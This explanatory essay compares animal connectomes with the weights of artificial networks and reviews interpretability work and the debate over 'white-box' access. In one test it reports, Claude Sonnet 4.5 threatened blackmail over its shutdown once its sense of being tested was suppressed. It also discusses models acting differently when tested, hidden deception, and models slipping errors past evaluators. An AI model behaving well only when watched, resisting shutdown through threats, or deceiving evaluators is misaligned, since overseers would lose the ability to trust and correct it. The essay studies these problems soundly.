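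The smallest network has two neurons, and ARC could build a perfect version by hand. In that version, one neuron ends with the second number minus the first, and the other ends with the first minus the second. Each neuron replaces a negative total with zero, so only one stays active, and it identifies the smaller number. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0, so the network picks the first position.

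The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights are slightly off. ARC worked out how far off they are and predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. An equally precise estimate from testing would have required tens of thousands of examples. The explanation involves about 40 bits of surprise, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads, and ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount training put in.

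ARC reached this result by dividing the possible inputs into regions and checking each one. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the method soon becomes impractical. For the network with 32 weights, ARC cut the work by using approximate symmetries among the weights.

The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons, and ARC figured out what five of them do. One holds the largest number before the most recent one. Two others leave out one particular earlier number, take the maximum of the others so far, and subtract the most recent number. Leaving numbers out is useful because the second-largest number is the maximum once the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to design a network with 22 neurons, which was 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's remaining 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to the neurons in its design.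 ARC says that a good enough estimate for this network, or for most of the larger ones in the collection, would be a "major research breakthrough".

Nanda and colleagues could explain a network with more than 200,000 weights while ARC is stuck on one with 432, partly because the larger network is much more regular. Nearly everything in it reduces to five frequencies. ARC's standard is also much higher than most people would set. In worm biology, knowing the roles of five of 16 neurons and having a working design based on them would count as good progress. ARC says "interpretability" may not be the best name for its goal, because it wants a method a computer can run, whether or not people can follow it.

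### Language models with most of their connections removed

Large language models have billions of weights, and one weight can play a different role in each of many circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid this problem by training language models in which most weights had to be zero. They then removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance on a simple task. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict text about as well.

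The researchers also did the opposite, deleting only the small circuit, which badly damaged performance on the task. The circuits were therefore necessary as well as sufficient, though including more connections made them more accurate.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this analysis to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. Most of a sparse model looks interpretable if the zero weights are also counted, but they need no explanation, so the result for the nonzero weights is more informative.

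These models are easier to understand because their makers trained them to be, but this also makes them less capable. Gao and colleagues report that they could not yet keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. This might eventually let researchers use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one, but Gao and colleagues compared circuits on tasks much simpler than most of what people use language models for.

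### Tracing one answer at a time

Anthropic's researchers work on ordinary models and try to explain one response at a time. In their method, circuit tracing, they train a separate network to break the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to stand for one recognizable thing, such as a place or a part of speech. They then estimate how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output, and show the results in an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the answer.

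In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does arithmetic and plans rhymes, among other things. They reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That rate is useful for research, but the method will probably fail when someone needs to understand one particular response, perhaps because the model did something dangerous.

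Even a good graph covers only one prompt. In a later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) note that such a graph can show which features caused an output but not which concepts an activation would generally lead the model to put into words. They built a tool that finds those concepts and needs less compute than a graph does.

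### Reading words from the middle of a model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds to a list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies these numbers by a fixed table to get a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what comes next. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to read the stream in the middle of the model, where the numbers may be in a different format.

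To translate them, the researchers nudged the stream at a middle layer, mathematically speaking, and calculated how much each nudge would change the final layer:

*J* = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in the middle layer)
word scores = final table × *J* × (stream at the middle layer)

The formula leaves out two rescaling steps. The average covers a thousand prompts and many positions in each. If a small nudge triples by the final layer in one context and stays the same in another, the average effect is a factor of 2. Averaging separates a pattern's general effect on what the model is likely to say from its effect in one particular sentence. Gurnee and colleagues call the tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

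The words the lens produces are often absent from both the prompt and the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" partway through the computation. To test whether this pattern affected the answer, the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", and the answer changed to 6. Swapping "France" for "China" also changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent.

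Most of the model's activity lies outside these patterns, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. When they split the activity that represents a concept into two parts, the part inside the J-space made up only 6% to 7% of the variation. Yet swapping that part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. The model does some tasks without the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space during a Spanish passage, the model's answer for the language changed to French, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

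The invited responses from outside experts were mostly enthusiastic. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the swaps as "an experiment that remains a dream for neuroscientists". They also point out that a model's account of how it works can be wrong. The earlier circuit tracing had shown that a model's description of how it adds two numbers has little to do with the method it uses.

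Anthropic has used the lens to check models for hidden problems. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it would soon be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it detected a test, although suppressing the patterns may also have disturbed other parts of its processing.

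The researchers also used the lens to explain the effect of a new training method. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it should write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. The model became more honest even in tasks where nobody interrupted it, and its average dishonesty score on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing 176 patterns for words such as "ethical" raised the score to 0.22. On a second benchmark, the same kind of suppression undid only part of the improvement, so the suppressed patterns did not account for all of the training's effect.

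Gurnee and colleagues list many limits:

- The lens can only show concepts that have a single-token name, so "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction meant to hijack a model) appears as two separate words.
- It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate to one another.
- In roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly noise, and later on some of it still makes no sense to the researchers.
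- They don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and they can't predict which tasks will use it.

A list of words is also easy to overinterpret. When the researchers told a model not to think about something while it copied a sentence, "damn" appeared in the lens on 82% of trials. They tentatively suggest that the model had registered its failure to suppress the thought, but say the instruction itself might have triggered the word.

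### The argument over what the field has achieved

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that years of such research had produced little insight into how AI systems behave. They blamed the assumption that researchers can explain a complex system by starting from its smallest parts, and recommended studying larger patterns of activity instead. Four months earlier, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and many universities had also openly discussed their field's difficulties in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025).

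Work since then partly supports the critics. Nobody has explained a large language model from its weights upward, and ARC's difficulty with 432 weights suggests that nobody is close. The J-lens is also nearer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended, since it reads patterns spread across many neurons. But Anthropic used it to find things that the models' output did not show, which counts against the claim that looking inside models yields little insight.

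Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now heads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends partial understanding on practical grounds. In his response to the Anthropic paper, he says he reproduced its core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. He wants to use the J-lens to audit Google's Gemini models and expects it to be "moderately useful", mainly for suggesting explanations for an auditor to test. He expects it to produce many false positives and miss some important things, and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. He says almost no existing interpretability technique does better.

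This is a reasonable defense of the J-lens as a tool, but accepting it means accepting much of the criticism. An auditor who uses the lens to find a problem can confirm it by other means, but one who finds nothing has learned much less, since the lens may have missed a problem.

Given the same difficulties, ARC instead thinks that researchers with more ambitious goals have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. It argues that if people are ever to understand a model with billions of weights completely, they will probably first have to find it easy to understand one with a few hundred.

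## What the wiring gave in each case, and what was missing

ARC can read all 432 weights of the network it is studying and run it on any input, so it has nothing left to measure, but it still lacks an explanation. Most of the animal cases lack measurements, and some also lack an explanation.

Scheffer and Meinertzhagen (2021), in *A connectome is not enough*, borrow a definition of understanding from engineering: being able to predict, without an experiment, what will happen when someone disables or activates a part of the system. They add that some people also want a short, intuitive account of how the system reaches its result. The table below lists a measurement as missing if an unknown property of the cells prevents the prediction, and an explanation as missing if the numbers are available but nobody has the short account.

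| Case | What the wiring supplied | What researchers had to add | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm: touch | A short list of cells and their order from skin to muscle | Ablations, the genes for the touch channel, signs guessed from behavior | Measurement: signs of the chemical synapses, site of habituation |
| Worm: finding food | The four main interneurons after the sense organs | Receptor types, recordings, modulators | Both: modulator levels, and how cells that track several movements at once steer the worm |
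| Worm: crawling | Which cells drive which muscles, and why the two sides alternate | Stretch sensing by the B neurons | Measurement: which of several possible mechanisms makes the rhythm |
| Worm: stimulating one neuron at a time | Which direct connections can exist | Strengths fitted to recordings | Both: the share of peptide signals, and a readable account of the fitted model |
| Fly: taste and feeding | The route from sugar neurons to MN9 | Predicted transmitters, one tuned gain, a simple rule for spikes | Measurement: baseline activity, peptides, hunger |
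| Fly: virtual bodies | A link from sugar to feeding | Trained walking controllers, hand-chosen links to the body | Measurement: how the nerve cord, muscles and joints behave |
| Fly: seeing motion | Which points in view each cell compares | An assumed purpose and 734 trained numbers | Mostly measurement: one recording rules out many wrong models |
| Fly: compass | Which cells form the ring | Ring-attractor theory, a few strengths per cell type | Measurement: how a real fly keeps the ring balanced |
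| Fly: learning odors | Which dopamine neurons reach which outputs | A learning rule and the share of each cell type that responds | Both: the model fails at the measured shares |
| Microprocessor | Every part and connection | The known rule for a transistor | None for engineers; explanation for the standard brain-research methods |
| Small trained networks | Every weight | Long manual analysis | Explanation, except in the simplest networks |
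| Language models | Every weight | Tools that translate activations into features or words | Explanation |

The wiring was most useful for narrowing the candidates, usually to few enough that researchers could choose among them through experiments or training. It helped most where the route from sense organ to muscle was short.

Biologists still have more than one explanation of crawling. Recording from B neurons while they get their normal drive but the body can't bend would probably rule out at least one.

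In the worm's head, measurement has partly closed the gap in predicting responses, but the model by Creamer and colleagues, which predicts them well, is hard to interpret. In odor learning, a better measurement made the model perform worse, and nobody yet knows whether the model lacks some other quantity or describes learning incorrectly.

### What a connectome and a weights file each contain

A public release of a language model usually consists of the weights, a short configuration file that describes the layers, and the vocabulary. The table compares these files with a connectome.

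| Property | In a connectome | In an artificial network's files |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Absent; modelers infer it from transmitters and receptors | The sign of each weight |
| Gain | Absent; the synapse count is a rough stand-in | The size of each weight |
| Timing | Absent | A fixed order of steps |
| Cell properties | Shape and position, but not channels or thresholds | The function each neuron applies |
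| Gap junctions | Many in the worm maps, none in FlyWire; never how much current they pass | No counterpart |
| Modulators | Absent | No counterpart; attention changes with the input, but the weights determine how |
| Plasticity | One moment in the animal's life, with no rule for change | Weights that normally stay fixed in use; the training rule is absent |
| Glia (the nervous system's other cells) | In the images, but seldom in the table of connections | No counterpart |
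| Body | Some synapses onto muscle, but no forces or feedback | No body; the software around the model is absent |

Knowing a neuron's transmitter isn't enough to fill in the first three rows. T5, the fly cell that detects moving dark edges, needs its inputs to act differently at the base and tip of its branch, but its main inputs all seem to release acetylcholine. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen conclude that T5 probably has different receptors at different places along the branch, so a modeler would need to know which receptors the cell makes and where they are.

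A wiring diagram without gap junctions misses many connections, at least in the worm. In *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, Emmons counts 1,241 gap-junction connections among the adult hermaphrodite's 5,808, or 21%. Nobody knows the figure for the fly. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen suggest a way to estimate it without seeing the junctions. The candidates would be pairs of cells that touch in the connectome and, according to gene data, make matching gap-junction proteins. They call this method plausible but unproven.

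Some modulators reach much of the brain from very few cells. Biologists think that only four neurons in the fly make the peptide SIFamide, which affects sleep and sexual behavior, while receptors for it are widespread. Anyone judging those four neurons by their wiring alone would greatly underestimate their influence. Isabel Beets, who co-led the mapping of the worm's peptide network, told The Transmitter that it isn't fully accurate to think of peptides as just helping the synapses do their job.

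Even the properties a connectome records can change. In the lamina, just behind the fly's eye, the number of synapses rises and falls over the day, so the count depends partly on what time the animal died. Some fly neurons also switch daily between sending spikes and graded signals, which a model with the same rule for every neuron can't reproduce.

Most models leave out glia and the fluid around the cells. Glia remove transmitters and modulators, which helps determine how long a signal lasts and how far it spreads. The lamina alone has six types of glia, about half the number of neuron types they surround. The effect of a neuron's voltage also depends on the voltage of the surrounding fluid, which varies from place to place. In 2021, Scheffer and Meinertzhagen knew of no current effort to work out what effect this has in the fly.

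An artificial network's files contain everything needed to compute its response to a given input, but not the data it was trained on. Someone who finds a pattern in the weights can test what it does, but may not be able to tell which examples produced it.

The files also don't contain the prompts, which include what a user types and any standing instructions from the company that runs the model. The same weights can behave like a polite assistant or a rude character, depending on the prompts. The files don't contain the tools either, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Tools determine what the model's output does in the world, much as muscles determine what a spike in MN9 does.

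Finally, someone has to choose the sampling settings, which control how a program picks the next word from the model's scores. With the usual method, the chance of picking a word is proportional to

e^(score / *T*)

where *T* is a number called the temperature. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. Near zero, the program almost always picks the first word. Some releases suggest a temperature, but the person running the model can change it.

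People can write down the prompts, tools and sampling settings exactly because they choose them, but nobody can yet do the same for the modulators in a moving worm.

### Two cells with one diagram

A very small circuit shows how much sign and gain matter. Suppose cells A and B each send the other 10 synapses, and A also receives an outside input of 1. The wiring table has two entries, both 10. Let *w*(BA) be the strength of A's effect on B and *w*(AB) the strength of B's effect on A. If the cells simply add up their inputs, their activities settle at

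*x*(A) = 1 + *w*(AB) × *x*(B)
*x*(B) = *w*(BA) × *x*(A)

Putting the second equation into the first gives

*x*(A) = 1 / (1 − *w*(AB) × *w*(BA))

If each synapse has a gain of 0.05, 10 synapses have a strength of 0.5. The diagram doesn't show the signs, so there are four possibilities. Activity is relative to the cell's resting level, so a negative number means the cell is less active than at rest.

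| A's effect on B | B's effect on A | Activity of A | Activity of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excites | Excites | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Inhibits | Inhibits | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| Excites | Inhibits | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Inhibits | Excites | 0.80 | −0.40 |

An experimenter who records only A can't tell mutual excitation from mutual inhibition, because A settles at 1.33 in both. If the experimenter also records B, dividing B's activity by A's gives *w*(BA), and the first equation then gives *w*(AB).

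Now suppose each synapse has a gain of 0.11, so the strength is 1.1. When both connections have the same sign, a signal going from A to B and back returns 1.21 times as large, so activity grows until the cells are as active or as quiet as they can be. At a strength of 0.5, the signal came back a quarter as large, and the signal and its echoes added up to 1.33 (1 + 0.25 + 0.06 + …).

When an input turns on two cells that excite each other, both stay on after the input stops. This is a latch, a simple form of memory. If the cells inhibit each other, the pair works as a switch: one stays on and holds the other off until a strong enough input reverses them.

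The mixed circuits depend on timing too. If A excites B, B inhibits A, and both adjust gradually at the same speed, they settle at 0.45 and 0.50. But if each signal arrives after a fixed delay, the correction comes too late, and their activity swings back and forth, more widely each time.

All of these circuits have the same wiring diagram. Real neurons can behave in still more ways, because their own electrical properties matter. In 1996 Eve Marder and two colleagues took two unconnected crab neurons and used a computer to create inhibitory synapses between them. The cells took turns being active, rather than one staying active and keeping the other silent. Changing the strength of the synapses, or one of the currents in the cells' membranes, greatly changed the length of each cycle.

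### One rhythm from many settings

Circuits with different properties can also produce similar activity, which is called degeneracy. The best-studied case is the stomatogastric ganglion, the circuit that moves a crab's or lobster's stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modeled the part that produces the fast stomach rhythm, in which three kinds of cell are active in a fixed order.

They reduced the circuit to three cells joined by seven inhibitory synapses. A pacemaker cell bursts by itself and silences two followers, called LP and PY. When the inhibition wears off, the followers rebound and fire, LP first and then PY. The researchers gave four of the synapses five possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to nearly fix the receiving cell's voltage, and the other three synapses six. They also used five versions each of the pacemaker and LP, and six of PY. The versions differed in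 their membrane currents. That makes

5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000 circuits

and they simulated all of them.

About 20% of the circuits produced the three bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which required 15 features of the rhythm to fall within the range recorded from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and nearly every synapse took every strength from zero to the maximum. Some of the successful circuits therefore lacked a synapse that others had.

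The settings still matter a lot, since almost 98% of the circuits failed. One synapse, from LP to PY, was stronger than the second-lowest nonzero value in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is weak in real animals too. Five circuits with identical synapses but different cells behaved in five different ways. In one, LP fired steadily while the other cells were silent. In another, PY burst only every second cycle, and in a third, LP and PY fired in the wrong order.

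Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, used their own experiments and models to examine critically whether real animals vary this much. Later measurements support the claim that animals vary, but by less than the models. In a conference abstract, *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) reports that many important properties of the circuit vary two- to sixfold between animals. That is a lot for circuits that behave alike, but in the models the strongest synapses were more than 30 times as strong as the weaker ones.

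Marder's group changed the temperature, acidity and potassium level around crab neurons. All the animals' rhythms coped well with large changes, but hidden differences between animals appeared when conditions became extreme enough to make the rhythms collapse. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* similarly describes circuits that produce nearly identical activity but fail in different ways when overheated. An experimenter who tests a circuit only under normal conditions could therefore pick the wrong settings and never notice.

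The synapses may matter less than the properties of the cells themselves. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 versions of the three-cell model with similar rhythms but widely different settings. They then randomly changed either the strengths of the synapses or the currents in the cells' membranes. In all 100 versions, the rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the membrane currents. The comparison is a little uneven, because the cells have 27 settings and the synapses only seven, and a circuit driven by a pacemaker may depend unusually heavily on its cells. Still, a connectome contains rough information about the seven synaptic strengths and nothing about the other 27 settings.

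### What neuroscientists concluded

In 2012, when the worm was still the only animal with a complete connectome, Anthony Movshon of New York University and Seung debated the value of such maps at Columbia University. Seung, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was probably the best-known advocate of mapping much larger brains. According to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, Movshon said that people had built many elegant experiments on the worm's map, but that it "by itself has not explained anything" and had not materially improved anyone's understanding of the worm.

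Movshon's first claim holds up well, since none of the behaviors in the first table follows from the wiring alone. The closest exceptions came after the debate, when Yan and colleagues predicted that the neuron PDB matters for movement and Seung predicted that Dm3 cells respond to lines. Each prediction required an assumption about how cells combine their inputs, and each needed an experiment to confirm it.

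The second claim is much harder to defend. Chalfie told Scientific American that without the connectome his group would not have known which cells in the touch circuit were connected. Bargmann, who attended the debate, said that her laboratory looks at the wiring diagrams every time it does an experiment. Chalfie and Bargmann are among the people who benefited most from the map, but the touch and food-search experiments support their view.

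The critics also argued that mapping the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would take far too long and that nobody would know how to interpret the result. Bargmann partly agreed. She opposed a "Manhattan Project for the connectome" because, unlike geneticists before the human genome project, neuroscientists were "not quite good enough at reading" connectomes. Dorkenwald and colleagues attribute the skepticism about wiring diagrams largely to a lack of technology, a limit that has since been overcome for the small brain of the fly. This progress addresses the objection about time better than the one about interpretation, since Movshon was criticizing a map that already existed.

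Many researchers concluded that a connectome is necessary but not sufficient. Varshney and colleagues wrote, more cautiously, that wiring may not be sufficient to understand a nervous system but is "likely necessary". The review *Connectomes* goes further, comparing the brain to a microprocessor and saying that nobody could make meaningful progress in reverse-engineering one without a detailed wiring diagram. The evidence that a connectome is not sufficient is overwhelming, but calling it necessary is too strong in some cases. For example, biologists understood the principle of the fly's compass before anyone had a full map of it, though finding out which cells carry it out would have taken far longer without the map.

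Scheffer and Meinertzhagen, who were working on fly connectomes, made the most detailed attempt to list what else is needed to explain the fly's behavior. Their table has 17 entries. Three require scaling up existing methods, and one of those, a connectome of the brain and nerve cord in both sexes, now exists. Another three are computational tools. The remaining 11 need new biological research, either because no method exists or because the best approach isn't clear.

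They expected two problems to hold up progress the most. One is combining data from many fields into a single working model, which brings little reward to any one laboratory. The other is that the effects of modulators may not simply add together, so combinations would need testing too. With 200 modulators, there would be 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs to check, not counting larger combinations.

They don't think that measurement would be enough. They cite the stomatogastric ganglion, where biologists can describe each kind of interaction fairly easily, yet the whole circuit's behavior has been notoriously hard to explain. They are more optimistic about the compass, odor learning and motion vision, where theory has already produced explanations that people can understand.

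According to Emmons's 2024 analysis, the functions of 26 of the worm's 46 classes of interneuron are still largely unknown, despite a nearly complete wiring map. Even the touch receptors, whose circuit is the best understood, send only 11% of their gap-junction output and 32% of their chemical output, measured by the size of the contacts, to the command interneurons. Much of the rest goes to cells that biologists have barely studied.

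Emmons uses the connections to suggest what many of these cells do. For instance, he divides the nervous system into groups of closely connected cells and proposes that three of these groups control searches at different distances, by moving the nose, the head or the whole body. He warns, however, that the boundaries between groups depend on the algorithm and on an arbitrary threshold.

Suggestions about a neuron's function based on its wiring need testing. Killing the neuron AVG had little or no visible effect on hermaphrodite worms, even though it connects to AVA, AVB and PVC, three of the main cells that control crawling. In males, AVG seems to serve partly as a landmark that helps other neurons find each other as they grow.

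Emmons therefore offers his suggestions as a guide to experiments. The interneurons DVC and PVT, for example, have nearly the same connections, though they come from different cell lineages. He suggests killing both in the same animal, since either one might make up for the loss of the other.

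## What the cases imply for the claim about artificial network weights

Testing Emmons's suggestion about DVC and PVT requires killing both cells in the same living worm. The equivalent experiment in an artificial network takes a line or two of code that sets two neurons to zero. This is one reason to hope that people will learn more about artificial networks from white-box access (the ability to read, copy and change every weight and activation) than biologists have learned about animals from wiring diagrams. AI researchers disagree about how much they will learn from white-box access, partly because they want to use it for different things.

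### Who claims what

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah points out that even a finished connectome would not show neuroscientists whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. People who study an artificial network have the weights as well as the connections, and they know how each neuron computes its output, so Olah writes that "in principle we have everything we need" to understand it. He admits that this is tricky, but says that anyone willing to look can read algorithms directly off the weights.

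Olah lists other advantages too. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise. They can build an input from scratch that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, which helps show whether a "dog head" neuron responds to the whole head or only to an ear. They can delete or edit any part, and everyone can study the same copy, whereas a neuroscientist soon loses access to any particular neuron. Image networks also reuse the same weights at every position in a picture, so they have far fewer distinct neurons. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early stages of one such network, against 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex. (The repeated columns of the fly's optic lobe give modelers a similar saving.)

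In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda said that networks aren't really black boxes, because people can see all the numbers and the simple arithmetic that combines them, but "We just don't know what any of it means." He calls seeing the numbers an enormous advantage. He once hoped to understand everything important in a model, but says this hasn't worked out. He no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because he thinks the part nobody understands will always be large enough to contain deception. He doubts that any other method could guarantee it either.

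The philosopher Chirimuuta similarly argues that builders know too much about their networks to call them literally black boxes, yet often can't say exactly how a network reached an answer. In the conference talk *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Yarkoni called the view that networks are so mysterious "both surprising and troubling".

"AI is easy to control", a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, describes AIs as white boxes and human brains as black boxes, and puts the risk of AI causing human extinction at about 1%. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, quotes their reasoning in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). If we could observe and modify everything in a human brain, they wrote, we could calculate which changes to its synapses would produce the behavior we want. They argued that AI developers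 can do this with gradient descent, while parents have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and their children sometimes do the exact opposite of what they ask.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, answered in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there". He sees access to the weights as a reason for hope, but the slow pace of interpretability research as a reason for doubt. He also worries that people who begin to understand a network will see how to make it more capable before they see how to make it safe, which is the order he expects.

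Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the essay, whose point had almost nothing to do with interpretability. Pope and Belrose meant that an optimizer that uses the weights controls a system better than one that works from outside, even if the person running it has no idea how the system works.

Byrnes had already argued with Belrose over the same words, her claim that people can analyze and manipulate artificial networks "at essentially no cost". He objected that a trained model is like a program with a billion unlabeled parameters and no documentation. She answered that running gradient descent costs almost nothing, and that she thought this was enough. Byrnes replied that how easy a system is to reshape has little to do with how easy it is to understand. His example was an old thermostat with a broken dial, which nobody can adjust but whose workings he could explain in 30 seconds.

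He therefore asks everyone to stop using "white box" and "black box", and offers two statements that he hopes all sides can accept:

- If a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to find a satisfying, intuitive answer to why it didn't say "banana". Airplane designers could explain an odd behavior of their airplane much faster.
- Anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and perform gradient descent on the weights. Nobody can do that even with a mouse brain.

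Byrnes thinks neither statement alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic about AI. The second is plainly true. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the post, doubted the "decades" in the first and guessed that researchers would have good tools for such questions in less than a decade. About a year and a half later, Anthropic's circuit tracing gave its researchers satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. "Decades" is therefore wrong for some prompts, but Byrnes wrote only "might", and he could still be right about the rest.

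### The argument from connectomes

The history of the worm suggests an argument against expecting much from weights:

1. Biologists have had a complete wiring diagram of the worm since 1986.
2. They still can't explain most of what the worm does.
3. They can't because a list of connections, however complete, is not an explanation.
4. The weights of an artificial network are also a list of connections.

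Therefore people can have all the weights of a network and still not understand it.

The 1986 diagram was incomplete, but missing connections are probably not the main obstacle to predicting behavior from wiring. Biologists knew the connections in the crab's stomach circuit and still couldn't predict what it would do.

Biologists can't explain most of the worm's behavior, but they can explain some of it, and they explained the touch response sooner because they had the wiring. This slow, partial success does not support the conclusion that access to an artificial network's weights is useless.

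The most doubtful step is the claim about why biologists fell short. The worm's map lacked signs, gains and modulators, and a weights file has no such gaps. So the biologists may have failed because they lacked numbers that AI researchers have, in which case their failure doesn't imply that AI researchers will fail too. This is the best reply to the argument, and the animal studies support it. Creamer and colleagues predicted the worm's responses well after learning the connection strengths from recordings, and the fly model by Shiu and colleagues became less accurate when they changed the sign of glutamate.

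But the model by Creamer and colleagues is still hard to interpret, so although filling in the missing numbers closed the gap in prediction, most of the gap in explanation remains.

Jonas and Kording, applying brain-research methods to their chip, and ARC, studying its 16-neuron network, also ended up with a gap in explanation, even though they had complete information about those systems. These cases can therefore support the argument that having complete weights is not the same as understanding a network, without citing the worm. They are also better evidence, because ARC's system is an artificial neural network and the worm's nervous system is only similar to one.

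In a connectome, biologists can recognize types of neurons by their shape and position, and each type tends to have its own job. Flyvis relied on these types to keep the number of unknowns small. A weights file has no equivalent, because the neurons in one layer of an artificial network look alike until someone studies their weights. Biologists' successes with connectomes may therefore carry over to artificial networks no better than their failures do.

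The cases with complete information do not support a gloomier conclusion, because some of the research succeeded and depended on that information. Nanda and colleagues got their first clue to how their network did modular addition from its weights. The Clock and the Pizza networks both learned to add, so someone who saw only their answers to easy sums could not have told which algorithm each used.

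The argument from connectomes shows that having the weights is different from understanding them, which Olah, Nanda and Soares all accept. It does not show that the weights won't lead to understanding. Soares says people can probably work out what goes on inside AIs, and Olah says only that they have what they need in principle. Their disagreement is over whether people can do it soon enough to matter.

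### Three uses of access

Much of the quarrel over white boxes disappears if one asks what someone wants to do with the weights. Suppose a tiny network takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and has two neurons:

*n*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*)
*n*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*)
output = *v*₁ × *n*₁ + *v*₂ × *n*₂

The two output weights, *v*₁ and *v*₂, are both 1. Anyone can predict what the network does with the inputs 5 and 3 by running it. The neurons' values are 2 and 0, so the output is 2.

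Someone else may want to change it, so that the output is 0 whenever *b* is larger. With 3 and 5, the output is 2 when it should be 0. If the error is the square of the difference, gradient descent changes each output weight by

change = −rate × 2 × (output − target) × neuron

With a learning rate of 0.05, *v*₂ changes by −0.05 × 2 × 2 × 2 = −0.4, from 1 to 0.6, and the output falls to 1.2. *v*₁ stays the same because its neuron is at 0. After ten such steps the output is about 0.01, and none of the steps requires knowing what the network computes.

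A third person may want to explain the network, and can do so in one sentence by saying that it gives the distance between the two numbers. With that explanation, anyone can predict the output for 1,000,000 and 999,999 without running the network.

Belrose and Pope are writing about changing a network, while the Soares passage that Pope objected to is about explaining one. Both claims can be true of this toy example and of a language model.

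The connectome cases are least informative about prediction, because anyone with an artificial network's weights can compute its exact response to a given input. But running a network predicts its responses only to the inputs somebody tries, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts that are just ten items long. Nanda adds that models are already good at detecting when people are testing them, and sometimes act differently when they do. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen borrow a definition of understanding from engineers that requires predicting a system's behavior without an experiment. Running the network is itself an experiment, so it doesn't count as understanding by that definition.

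The record has little direct bearing on changing a network either, since nobody has adjusted every synapse in a living brain. Adjusting every weight works very well in artificial networks. One calculation, which takes a few times as much computing as a single run, gives the direction to move each weight, even when there are billions. Someone without the weights would have to try changes one by one and see which helped.

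Still, results from training simulated connectomes point to a weakness in Belrose and Pope's position. Training selects networks by their score, and in Lappalainen and colleagues' work, the flyvis networks whose T4c cells preferred the wrong direction scored almost the same as the more fly-like ones. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who commented on Byrnes's post, raises the same problem for AI. He agrees that white-box access is an advantage, but worries that a model trained to satisfy evaluators will learn to make its outputs look good to them, for example by slipping in errors they miss.

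Belrose and Pope answer that gradient descent would remove the circuitry behind a secret plan, because the same parts could be used to improve performance. This is plausible for circuitry that makes the model perform worse than it could. It is less reassuring where a bad solution performs almost as well as a good one, as in the backward flyvis cells. Pope also argues that human values are easy for a network to learn, so a model would learn them before it became capable enough to do great harm. No connectome research tests that argument.

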